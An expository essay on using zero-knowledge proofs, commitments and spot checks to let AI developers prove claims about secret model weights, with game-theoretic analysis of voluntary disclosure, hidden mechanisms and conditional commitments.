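# Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Verifiable Self-Reports by AI Systems

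## What a zero-knowledge proof establishes about a report

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea. Digital currencies later used it to let a payer prove that a hidden transaction follows the rules, and cryptographers now also apply it to machine learning. In that setting, an AI system, or the developer that trains or serves it, tries to convince an overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival state, that will act on what it is told. A self-report is a claim about the AI system that the system or its developer makes to an overseer. The evidence for such a claim is often in things the developer will not share, especially the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them,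 that are set during training and determine how the model behaves.

Suppose a developer reports that "the model answering you is the one the evaluators tested", and a customer or an outside evaluator wants to check this, but the weights must stay secret. Without a proof, the customer cannot easily tell whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text on its way. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, warns that the quality of a reply is no reliable guide to its origin. Evaluators also cannot confirm that the public gets the model they tested, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Publishing the weights would settle the question, but they would no longer be secret. With Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, the provider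 instead publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and each reply arrives with a proof that those weights produced it, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

### Interactive proofs and what they give away

An interactive proof, as Goldwasser and colleagues defined it in 1985, is like a lecture in which the listener can interrupt with questions, whereas a proof in a book has to answer every question in advance. A prover and a verifier receive the same input, which encodes the statement, and exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier tosses coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the input's length n bounds the number of its steps. The definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power.

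Two conditions make this a proof. Completeness requires that when the statement is true, a prover who follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ, for every constant k once n is large enough. Soundness requires that when the statement is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/nᵏ. Because soundness covers every possible prover, including those using tricks nobody has thought of yet, the verifier does not have to trust the machine at the other end, or even know which machine it is, as long as the verifier's own coin flips are random.

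Neither condition protects a secret. A prover can show that a graph contains a Hamiltonian tour, a route that visits every point once and returns to its start, by displaying the tour, but the verifier then learns the tour itself. Goldwasser and colleagues used computing power to define how much knowledge a conversation gives away. Under their definition, a message conveys knowledge only if the recipient could not have produced it alone. A string of random bits conveys none, because the recipient could generate one by flipping coins. They give the example of a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversations at home without the officer, the call would convey no knowledge.

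The formal definition of zero knowledge uses a simulator, an efficient program that receives the true statement but neither the secret nor any help from the prover, and outputs transcripts that no efficient test can tell from real ones. A protocol is zero knowledge if such a simulator exists for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules to try to learn secrets. Nobody has to run the simulator. Its existence shows that the verifier could have produced an indistinguishable transcript without the prover.

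### One protocol, round by round

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives a protocol small enough to follow by hand. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. The statement, or public claim, is that two graphs G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic. The witness, or secret information that shows the claim is true, is a renumbering φ that turns G₀ into G₁. Each round has four steps.

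1. The prover picks a random renumbering π, applies it to G₁ and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1. This is a request to show that H is a renumbering of G₀ or of G₁ respectively.
3. On a 1 the prover sends π. On a 0 it sends the combined renumbering that applies φ first and π second.
4. The verifier applies the renumbering to the graph it asked about, and rejects unless the result is H.

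Suppose G₀ has four points and the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and φ sends the points 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 4, 1, 3. Then G₁ has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. If π swaps 2 and 3, then H has the lines 3–4, 4–1 and 1–2. If the challenge is 1, the prover sends π. If it is 0, the prover sends the renumbering that takes 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 4, 1, 2, which maps the lines of G₀ onto those of H. Either answer alone is a random renumbering. Anyone who had both answers for the same H could undo π and recover φ, so the prover draws a new π for every round and answers only once.

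Now suppose the two graphs are not isomorphic. The graph H that a cheating prover sends cannot be a renumbering of both, because the two graphs would then be renumberings of each other. The prover has to send H before the coin is flipped, and for at least one result of the flip it has no valid answer. A cheater therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, while an honest prover always passes.

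To show that the rounds leak nothing, Goldreich and colleagues construct a simulator that does not have φ. It guesses the coin, makes H by shuffling the graph that the guess points to, and runs the verifier's program on H to get its request. If the guess was right, the simulator can answer, and it records the round. If the guess was wrong, it rewinds the verifier's program to the start of the round and tries again. A shuffled copy of G₀ looks exactly like a shuffled copy of G₁, so the guess is right half the time, however the verifier picks its requests. Each round takes two attempts on average, and the finished transcript has exactly the same distribution as a real one.

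The simulator produces a convincing transcript by rewinding the verifier, which a real prover cannot do, so a dishonest prover cannot use the same method to cheat. But because a transcript can be simulated, it is not evidence for anyone who did not take part in the exchange. If an auditor ran 20 rounds with a developer, a regulator who was not involved would have no reason to accept the record, because the auditor could have forged it.

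The remaining chance of error comes from requiring secrecy. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* cites a 1994 theorem of Goldreich and Oren that zero-knowledge proofs must give up two features of ordinary mathematical proofs, perfect soundness and delivery in a single message. Ilango constructs proofs that have both features, but they satisfy a relaxed notion of zero knowledge, which the paper calls "effectively zero-knowledge".

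A developer who reports every day uses the same secret each time. Goldwasser and colleagues worried in 1985 about how often two parties could run a protocol on one secret key before too much of it leaked. If each run leaks a few bits, repeated runs eventually reveal the whole secret. Later definitions of zero knowledge address this by giving both the verifier and the simulator a string of prior knowledge, which can include notes from earlier runs, so that proofs run one after another still reveal nothing extra. However, the published statements reveal more as they accumulate. If each report includes one of the model's answers, a rival can collect the answers and train an imitation on them, however little the proofs reveal.

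### Commitments

A series of reports about a secret model is of little use if the developer can change the model between reports. A commitment prevents this. It is a short published value that fixes secret data, somewhat like a sealed envelope left on a table. The commitment is hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that whoever made it cannot later open it to different data.

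A common way to build a commitment is to feed the secret and a random string into a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The random string is needed for hiding, because without it an outsider who suspected that a secret model was a copy of a public one could hash the public weights and compare.

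Goldreich and colleagues proved that any commitment scheme yields a zero-knowledge proof for every statement in NP, the class of claims whose witnesses a computer can check quickly. The cryptographer Manuel Blum's protocol for proving that a graph has a Hamiltonian tour is an example. The prover shuffles the graph and commits separately, for each pair of points, to whether a line joins them in the shuffled copy. The verifier then flips a coin. Depending on the result, the prover either opens all the commitments and shows the shuffle, or opens only the commitments for the lines that make up the tour. A prover without a tour cannot meet both requests, and a verifier who sees only one answer never learns where the tour runs in the original graph. Any claim in NP can be translated into a claim about Hamiltonian tours, so this protocol could in principle prove any true claim in NP, but it would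 be far too slow for a claim about a large model.

### From conversation to document

Rounds of questions suit two parties who are online together, but a developer that publishes a report wants to convince readers it will never meet. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described a way to remove the live verifier from protocols in which the verifier only sends public coin tosses. The prover gets the coin tosses from a hash function instead. In the graph protocol, it would prepare graphs H₁ to Hₖ all at once, hash them together with G₀ and G₁, and take the k coin tosses from the result. It cannot tailor the graphs to the coin tosses, because changing any graph changes the hash. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the answers, so one overseer can pass the proof to the next as a document.

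Twenty rounds are no longer enough, because a cheater can privately try batch after batch of graphs until the hash produces coins that suit the cheater. That takes about a million tries, which a computer can do very quickly. With 128 rounds, a cheater would expect to need about 2¹²⁸ tries, which is out of reach. The hash must also cover the whole statement. If part is left out, a cheater may be able to fix the messages first and then choose a statement to fit them. The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can consult, but no actual program is one. Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai showed in 2003 that some protocols are secure with live coins but insecure with any real hash function, so the Fiat–Shamir step adds an assumption that the live version did not need.

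The proofs that developers would attach to AI reports are mostly zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). "Succinct" means that the proof is short and usually takes far less work to check than repeating the computation would. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish arguments from proofs in the strict sense. An argument's soundness is weaker because it holds only against cheaters with limited computing power. Convincing proofs of false statements may exist, but nobody can feasibly find them.

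Reports about models depend on the "of knowledge" part of "argument of knowledge". Suppose the developer proves only that there exist weights that match the commitment and give this answer. If the commitment is a short hash, this proves almost nothing, because an astronomical number of possible weight settings share any given hash value, and some of them surely give the answer. The overseer needs to know that the developer actually has such weights. Goldwasser and colleagues sketched what it could mean for a machine to know a secret: another efficient program could compute the secret if allowed to run the machine repeatedly and change its inputs. An argument of knowledge guarantees that any prover who succeeds meets this test. Binding then ensures that all answers proved against the same commitment come from the same weights.

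Hiding private information is optional in these systems. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency world often call proofs "ZK" when they are succinct but not zero-knowledge. A developer that relied on such a proof could leak some of the information it meant to protect.

### A neural network as a statement

For a zero-knowledge proof, a neural network is a long but ordinary calculation that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this layer after layer. F(w, x) denotes the result with weights w on input x. The developer's statement is "I know weights w and a random string r such that Commit(w, r) = c and F(w, x) = y." The input x, the output y, the commitment c and the calculation F are public. The witness consists of w and r.

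To prove this, the prover breaks F into small equations. For example, one unit might take two inputs and output their weighted sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the weighted sum is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output y is correct exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0. For inputs 3 and 2 and secret weights 2 and −1, s is 4, and y = 4 satisfies all three conditions. A claimed output of 5 fails because 5 × (5 − 4) is not zero. The prover adds every intermediate value to the witness, and the proof shows that all the equations hold without revealing those values. A large language model needs an enormous number of such equations for each word, and according to Constantin, even FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of an unproved reply.

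Defining F involves choices that an overseer might care about. Many proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, while the chips that serve a model use rounded decimals, so F may only closely approximate the model that customers use. Language models also usually pick each next word at random according to computed probabilities, so F has to specify where the randomness comes from. If the prover may choose it freely, the proof shows only that the model could have given this answer.

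### Four things a report might claim

The statement above covers one kind of self-report, that a particular model produced a particular output. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) traces proofs of this kind from image-recognition networks to large language models. Such a proof does not show whether the model is any good. A lying model's outputs can be proved as easily as an honest model's, provided that they came from the committed weights.

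A developer may instead claim that the model passed a test. The statement becomes "I know the weights behind c, and T(w) = 1", where T is the certification predicate, the exact yes-or-no test that the proof shows the committed model passed. Chiesa and colleagues cite two such systems: ZkAudit, which verifies audit computations over private models and training data, and OATH, which certifies that a model's decisions are fair while protecting the model and its users' data. They add that someone must have specified the audit as an ordinary computation. The certificate's value then depends on T. If T checks the model's score on 1,000 published questions, a developer can train the model on those questions and truthfully prove that it passed.

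A proof about training would establish that a given training procedure, run on data the developer knows, produces the weights committed to in c. The witness for this statement also includes the data. The proof would not establish where the data came from or whether their labels are correct, because the calculation takes the data and labels as given.

The last kind of claim is that what the AI system says is true, which arithmetic on the weights often cannot settle. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The AI system is itself the prover, the employer is the verifier, and the secret is now the medical file. They write the claim as "there exists w such that Dᶠ(x, w) = 1", where x is the published conclusion, w is the file, and D is a checking procedure that queries f, an oracle.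 An oracle is an outside source of answers that the computation consults. It is a physician in this example and a laboratory test in another, about the properties of a secret drug molecule.

The report about the tested model needs two links. A proof with each reply ties that reply to c. Someone must also tie the evaluation to c, for instance by requiring the same kind of proof with every answer the model gives during testing. Financial audits avoid this complication because readers see the same balance sheet the auditor certified, whereas a model's customers get new answers that the evaluator never saw.

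### Where the trust goes

All of these proofs cover only a precisely specified computation. Allen and colleagues write the guarantee as Output = Program(Input), and distinguish it from the earlier step of turning a human intention into a program. In their example, a driver wants a car to halt at stop signs. A proof could show that the sign-detecting program ran as written on the camera images, but the program might still miss signs. Inputs can also be wrong. A system can authenticate that a weather report came from a particular website, but this doesn't show that the report is accurate.

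An overseer that accepts a proof therefore relies on the choice of statement, the software that checks the proof, and some mathematical assumptions, instead of the developer's word about a model that only the developer could inspect. For most overseers that is a good exchange, because outsiders can examine all of these, but someone has to do so. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, and running code, and Pogorelec reports that its makers do not promise that the three agree. A person still has to read the formal statements and judge whether they mean what the paper's readers think they mean.

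Proving better statements will not help when a developer chooses not to report. A developer whose model fails the test can send no proof, and working out what an overseer should conclude from a missing proof requires game theory.

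## Voluntary disclosure and hidden mechanisms in signalling games

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how a party with private information can convince a party without it, and when the informed party will want to. Their models have a sender that knows its own type, such as the quality of its product, and a receiver that sees the sender's message and then acts. In AI reporting, the sender is the developer, its type might be how safe its model is, and the receiver is the overseer. The overseer has to work out which types would have sent the message it received and which would have sent nothing.

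### Three kinds of message

A costly signal works because it costs some types more than others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer pays 2 to workers it believes to be productive and 1 to everyone else. An amount y of education costs a productive worker y/2 and a less productive one y. If the employer requires y = 1.5 for the higher wage, a productive worker who studies gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. A less productive worker who studies would get only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they choose not to. The employer can then identify the productive workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing. A developer could send such a signal by promising to compensate anyone its model harms, since the promise costs more to a developer that expects harm.

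Cheap talk is a message that is free to send and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can still carry some information if the two sides want similar things. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The overseer wants its estimate to match the truth, the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the value that side wants. In the most informative equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own), the developer tells the overseer only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the overseer then estimates 0.65 or 0.15. If the developer wants the estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, the overseer learns nothing from its claims. The overseer also learns nothing from a developer that wants the highest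 possible rating, because that developer would make the same claim whatever the truth was.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed verifiable disclosure in 1981. In this setting, a sender can stay silent but can't lie. *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a later survey by Milgrom (2008), gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime costs. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show. A zero-knowledge proof makes a claim about secret weights verifiable in this sense, apart from the tiny chance of error that soundness allows.

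### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Each developer knows its score, can prove it for free, and wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. If everyone stays silent, the overseer estimates 0.5 for each of them, so developers above 0.5 do better by proving their scores. Those who remain silent then average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 do better by proving theirs too. The average among the silent drops to 0.125, and this continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, an overseer would not need to make reports compulsory.

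Voluntary disclosure often doesn't work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) points out that firms keep valuable information private, defendants stay silent and politicians withhold old tax returns, even though this often makes audiences suspicious.

One explanation is that some senders are unable to disclose anything. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this point to work by Ronald Dye in 1985 and Hyun Song Shin in 1994. Suppose a quarter of developers lack the software to prove anything, whatever their score, and the overseer can't tell which ones. In equilibrium, developers that can prove their score also stay silent if it is below 1/3, and the overseer estimates a score of 1/3 for any silent developer. Half of the silent developers are then hiding a low score, and the other half have no way to prove theirs. The cut-off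 falls as proof software spreads, and would be 1/11 if only 1% of developers lacked the software.

Unravelling also requires an audience that is sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. A regulator with expert staff may interpret it better than the experiment's subjects did, but many people who rely on reports about AI are ordinary customers.

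According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a sender may stay silent because it doesn't know what the audience wants. A developer that proves its model refuses 20% of medical questions might please a safety regulator but put off a hospital. If the developer doesn't know who will act on the report, saying nothing may be safer.

The receiver might also use the truth against the sender. Suppose a buyer values a product at somewhere between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the seller has no costs. Without more information, the seller charges 0.5. A buyer who proved a value of 0.8 would be charged 0.8, so a buyer with that value stays silent. But a buyer with a value of 0.4 gains by proving only that the value is below 0.5, because the seller's best price is then 0.25. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses such games in general and finds that the sender's possible equilibrium payoffs are virtually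 the same as under information design, where the sender commits to a reporting rule before learning its information (*Dynamic Information Design*, 2020). In some equilibria, however, the sender does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose. A developer is in a similar position if a regulator would tighten the rules after seeing proof that compliance is cheap.

### When disclosure has a price

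The remaining standard explanation for silence is the cost of disclosure. Let c be this cost, in the same units as the score, and suppose a developer's payoff is the overseer's estimate of its score, minus c if it discloses. Developers with scores below some cut-off t stay silent, and the overseer estimates each of their scores as the group's average, t/2. A developer at the cut-off gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so every developer with a score below 2c stays silent.

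Suppose that without proofs, a developer has to show outsiders its weights, and the risk to its secrets makes c = 0.3. Then 60% of developers stay silent. If proofs cut c to 0.05, the silent share falls to 10%. These values of c are invented, but the silent share is 2c for any c below 0.5, and above that nobody discloses.

Lowering the disclosure cost c hurts some developers. When c is 0.3, a developer with a score of 0.2 stays silent and gets an estimate of 0.3. When c is 0.05, silence brings an estimate of only 0.05, so the developer proves its score and is left with 0.15 after the disclosure cost. All developers with scores below 0.35 are worse off at the lower cost, even though disclosure is voluntary. They therefore have a reason to oppose the technology even if it leaks nothing.

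Computing the proof also costs money. If this adds 0.1 to the 0.05, the silent share is 30%. If it adds 0.25, the share returns to 60%, so the proofs don't reduce silence at all. A developer can lose its weights only once but must pay for computing every proof, so a proof that is worthwhile for a yearly report may be far too expensive for every reply. An overseer could pay for the computing, though it can't make a developer's secrets less valuable.

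### Committing to a rule that nobody sees

A company may also want to convince others that it will follow a rule it has not published. In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome. For example, an auction turns bids into a winner and a price. The designer normally announces the mechanism so that participants can check beforehand that its terms are acceptable to them, and afterwards that the designer followed it.

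The announcement can give away secrets. If a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a seller's most profitable price is halfway between its cost and 100, so a buyer who sees a price of 70 can work out that the cost is 40. The seller could leave the price with a trusted intermediary, but the intermediary might leak it. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for the right to publish a poem, and the lawyer leaked it to the publisher.

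*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023; revised June 2026) replaces the intermediary with zero-knowledge proofs. It focuses on two properties that participants usually care about. A mechanism is individually rational if nobody who reports truthfully can expect to lose by taking part, and incentive compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting.

1. A public source supplies random bits that neither side controls.
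2. The designer publishes a commitment to the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed mechanism has both properties.
3. The participants check the proof and report their types, for example what an item is worth to them.
4. The designer announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed mechanism produces it from those reports. The participants check this proof too.

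The designer never reveals the mechanism to anyone, even afterwards.

### A sale between one seller and one buyer

The simplest case in the paper is a single item with a hidden price. The seller commits to a price s, the buyer reports a value v, and the sale goes ahead at price s if v is at least s. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the report affects only whether the sale happens, not the price. This depends on the commitment, because a seller who could still change s after hearing v would charge v.

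Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 and the seller picks 5, which is 101 in binary. The public random bits determine two numbers, g and h. For each binary digit, the seller picks a secret exponent, raises g to that power if the digit is 0 or h if it is 1, and publishes the remainder after dividing the result by a large prime. With a toy prime of 23, g = 2, h = 3 and exponents 4, 5 and 7, the seller publishes 12, 9 and 2, which are the remainders of 3⁴, 2⁵ and 3⁷.

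The buyer learns nothing from the 12, because it is also the remainder of 2¹⁰ and so could equally stand for a 0. With a prime this small, the seller could cheat by finding both exponents and opening the digit either way. Anyone who found both exponents could also calculate which power of g gives h. Finding that power is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it on an ordinary computer when the prime has hundreds of digits. Neither side may choose g and h, because a seller who had built h as a known power of g could open every digit both ways.

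If the buyer reports 6, the seller reveals the three exponents, the buyer checks that the price is 5, and the sale goes ahead. If the buyer reports 2, the seller has to prove that the price is at least 3 without revealing anything more. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 exactly when its first or second digit is 1 and its first or third digit is 1. So the seller proves that it knows an exponent of h for the first or second published number, and likewise for the first or third, without showing which, because a buyer who learned that the first digit was 1 would know that the price was at least 4.

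In 1994, Ronald Cramer and colleagues published a way to prove such "or" statements. To prove knowledge of one exponent, the seller sends a random-looking number, the buyer replies with a random challenge, and the seller gives an answer it could not work out without the exponent. A seller that knows the challenge in advance can fake this exchange. For two published numbers, the seller splits the buyer's challenge into two parts that add up to it. The seller can choose one part in advance and fake that half, but the buyer's challenge then fixes the other part, which the seller needs a real exponent to answer. The buyer can't tell which half is fake. The Fiat–Shamir method from the previous section can remove the need for a live challenge.

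A single fixed price is automatically incentive compatible, but other mechanisms need a proof. In another example by Canetti and colleagues, the buyer pays s₁ for a 50% chance of getting the item and s₂ for the other 50%. If half the reported value is below s₁, the buyer gets nothing. If it is at least s₁ but below s₂, the buyer gets only the first 50% chance, for s₁. Otherwise, the buyer gets the item for s₁ + s₂. Suppose s₁ is 4 and s₂ is 1. A buyer who values the item at 6 and reports this honestly gets nothing, because 3 is below 4, but the same buyer could get the item for 5 by reporting 8. The mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when s₁ is no larger than s₂, so the seller proves that inequality about the hidden prices, digit by digit.

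The method also covers mechanisms that use chance. The seller commits to a random number, the buyer then sends another, and the mechanism combines the two. The result is random as long as either side chose honestly. A developer that serves a language model could do the same to show that it had not picked the most convenient of the model's possible answers.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's general theorem covers any mechanism that a computer can run, with any number of participants. Given a limit B on the number of computing steps a cheater can take and a limit ε on the cheater's chance of success, it shows that a single protocol can meet four requirements.

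- Implementing: a designer that follows the instructions always passes the checks, and the outcome is the one its mechanism gives.
- Committing: for any designer strategy that takes at most B steps, there is a mechanism with the proven properties, fixed before anyone reports a type. The probability that both checks pass and the outcome differs from that mechanism's is at most ε.
- Hiding: suppose two mechanisms have the same proven properties and give the same outcome. A program that takes at most B steps and reads the whole exchange is almost equally likely to answer "this is the first mechanism" in both cases. The two probabilities differ by at most ε.
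- Computationally unobtrusive: honest participants need little more computing than if the designer had published the mechanism. The extra work grows very slowly as B rises or ε falls.

The theorem holds if any one of four standard assumptions about the hardness of certain problems is true. One is that RSA, a widely used encryption method, is hard to break. Another is that the learning with errors problem is hard to solve, which cryptographers expect to remain true even with quantum computers. The worked example of a sale relies on discrete logarithms and would not withstand quantum computers. Participants also need to trust the software that checks the proofs, which Canetti and colleagues compare to relying on a web browser's encryption.

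Their simple auctions can run on a smartwatch, but that doesn't carry over to neural networks. The fourth requirement describes how resource use grows and permits a large constant factor, and a mechanism containing a large model would be enormously longer than one that is just a price of a few digits.

Hiding also has limits, because the outcome can reveal what was hidden. For example, a buyer who gets the item in the simple sale learns the exact price. A failed check exposes a cheating designer, but someone else has to punish it.

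For AI, the most important limit is again the choice of statement to prove. Canetti and colleagues note that many possible uses of zero-knowledge proofs lack a clear statement to prove. They chose mechanism design partly because economists largely agree on which properties matter. They suggest that a firm could prove to a regulator that its mechanism obeys the law, and mention an antitrust lawsuit alleging that Google had adjusted the minimum prices in its auctions. But they exclude cases where a regulator must see the mechanism to judge whether it respects the spirit of the law. Proving that a model is safe is closer to those cases than to proving incentive compatibility.

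An overseer could also have the hidden mechanism. A regulator could commit to a secret set of test questions and a pass mark, let the developer commit to its weights, and later prove that it had marked the model's answers by the rule it fixed at the start. This would prevent the developer from training on the questions and the regulator from changing the pass mark after seeing the result.

### Disclosure on conditions

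Sometimes a party is willing to disclose information only to someone who has promised not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers to split the territory. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and an inspection that proved its strength would show where. An earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), works through the algebra.

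Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If country 1 thinks the probability that country 2 is strong is below 0.6, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. A strong country 2 rejects it and fights, and expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Allowing an inspection would prove its strength and get it an offer of 0.5 without a war, but country 1 would then attack the weak point that the inspection revealed, leaving country 2 with less than 0.5. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, even though it would like to prove its strength.

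The paper's solution is a commitment device that examines the other players' devices, then chooses its player's action and whether to disclose that player's type to each of them. Country 2's device discloses country 2's type only if country 1's device commits to offering a strong country 0.6 and leaving the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from fighting a strong opponent.

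The main result is a folk theorem, the economists' name for a theorem that describes all the payoffs that equilibria can produce. Here, these are the payoffs that are both feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types and on shared random numbers, would produce them. They are interim individually rational if each player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could get while the other players punished it as hard as they could. The punishing players may share their private information with each other but not with the player they are punishing.

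To support such a plan, each player submits a device that checks whether all the other devices are the expected ones. If they are, everyone discloses and follows the plan. If one player has submitted something else, the others disclose only among themselves and carry out the punishment, so no player gains by deviating alone.

Earlier folk theorems had no verifiable disclosure. *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, covered conditional commitments in two-player games. Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extended the idea to private information, but it also requires payoffs to be incentive compatible, because players can lie about their types. This requirement rules out the peace deal above, since a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.6 instead of 0.3, a lie that verifiable disclosure prevents.

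Devices that accept only exact copies of the expected devices are fragile, so the paper also constructs a computer program that judges other programs by what they do. To keep programs from simulating each other forever, each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. This lets a cheat gain a little, at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 1 and ε is 0.01, that is about 0.02.

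The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but the players still have to agree on one of them. It also assumes that players can read each other's devices and trust that those devices control what happens. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems were this transparent at the time of writing. They add that AI systems from different developers might not be able to understand each other's commitments, and that showing another player one's source code may reveal the private information in it.

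Zero-knowledge proofs offer a simpler solution to the war example. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that country 2 would not need conditional disclosure if it could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. They expect similar problems between AI systems if they can disclose anything only by handing over all of a network's parameters. With a proof about committed weights, a system can disclose a property of its network without handing over the parameters.

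But proving one fact at a time isn't always enough. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, although each could prove it. A firm with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.32 and expects a profit of 0.32. If both firms disclosed their values and let the one with the higher value win with a tiny bid, a firm with a value of 0.8 would expect a profit of almost 0.64. Each firm would agree to this only if the other was bound to the same deal, so the firms need conditional commitments as well as proofs.

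### Does refusal amount to a confession?

Some advocates of verification argue that if a check would reveal no legitimate company or government secrets, refusing it amounts to a confession. Unravelling supports this when disclosure is free, everyone can disclose and everyone knows it. Even then, silence shows only that a developer is near the bottom of the scale, and even the least safe model may be safe enough.

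How strongly a refusal suggests that a developer would fail a test depends on how often developers who would pass also refuse. Suppose 5% of developers would fail and all of them refuse to take the test. If 10% of the others also refuse, because of the cost or because they don't trust the software, only about 34% of those that refuse would have failed. If just 1% of the others refuse, the figure is 84%. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022 after spending its customers' deposits, had not published a cryptographic proof of its reserves. This is consistent with the argument that firms with something to hide don't disclose, but to judge how strong a warning it was before the collapse, we would need to know how many solvent exchanges had not published a proof either.

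The condition that the check be harmless is also harder to meet than it looks. Even if the proof leaks nothing, the statement it proves may do harm. Attackers can learn which model to steal from a proof that a model scored 95% at finding software flaws. A developer may also object to the test. If the regulator counts every refusal as a safe response, a developer with a more useful model has a good reason not to submit that model.

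An overseer can make a developer's silence more informative by removing many of the innocent reasons for it. It can publish the exact statement to be proved well in advance, let developers' own experts examine the software, pay for the computing, and offer a confidential inspection to anyone who still objects to the proof. An overseer that deals with the same developer repeatedly can also check some of the developer's reports at random and penalise the false ones.

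## Spot checks over many rounds

If a developer knew which of its reports an overseer would check, it could be honest in those and cheat in the rest. Random checks prevent this, as long as the developer commits to its work before it learns which parts the overseer will check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea within a single answer. The developer reports that a model it had committed to produced the answer, commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, and then reveals a few values that the overseer picks at random.

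### One path through the network

Each neuron in a network turns the values from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. For neuron j this is aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where φ is a simple function and the sum runs over the neurons i that feed neuron j. The trace is the list of all activations for one input.

The developer commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. It hashes the values, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To open one value out of a million, it sends that value and about 20 hashes. The protocol has five steps.

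1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The protocol assumes that these are the weights of the right model.
2. When a query arrives, the developer runs the model, sends the output and commits to the trace.
3. The overseer replies with a random number. This fixes a path that starts at a random neuron in the output layer, moves to a random one of the neurons that feed it, and continues back to the input.
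4. For each neuron on the path, the developer opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed it, and the weights on those connections.
5. The overseer checks the openings against the commitments and recalculates each neuron on the path. If any value is wrong, it rejects the answer.

Checking neurons from all over the network would work less well than checking those along a path. Similar models have nearly the same activations in their early layers, so a check there usually passes even if one has been substituted for another. A path crosses every layer and ends at the input, which the overseer already knows.

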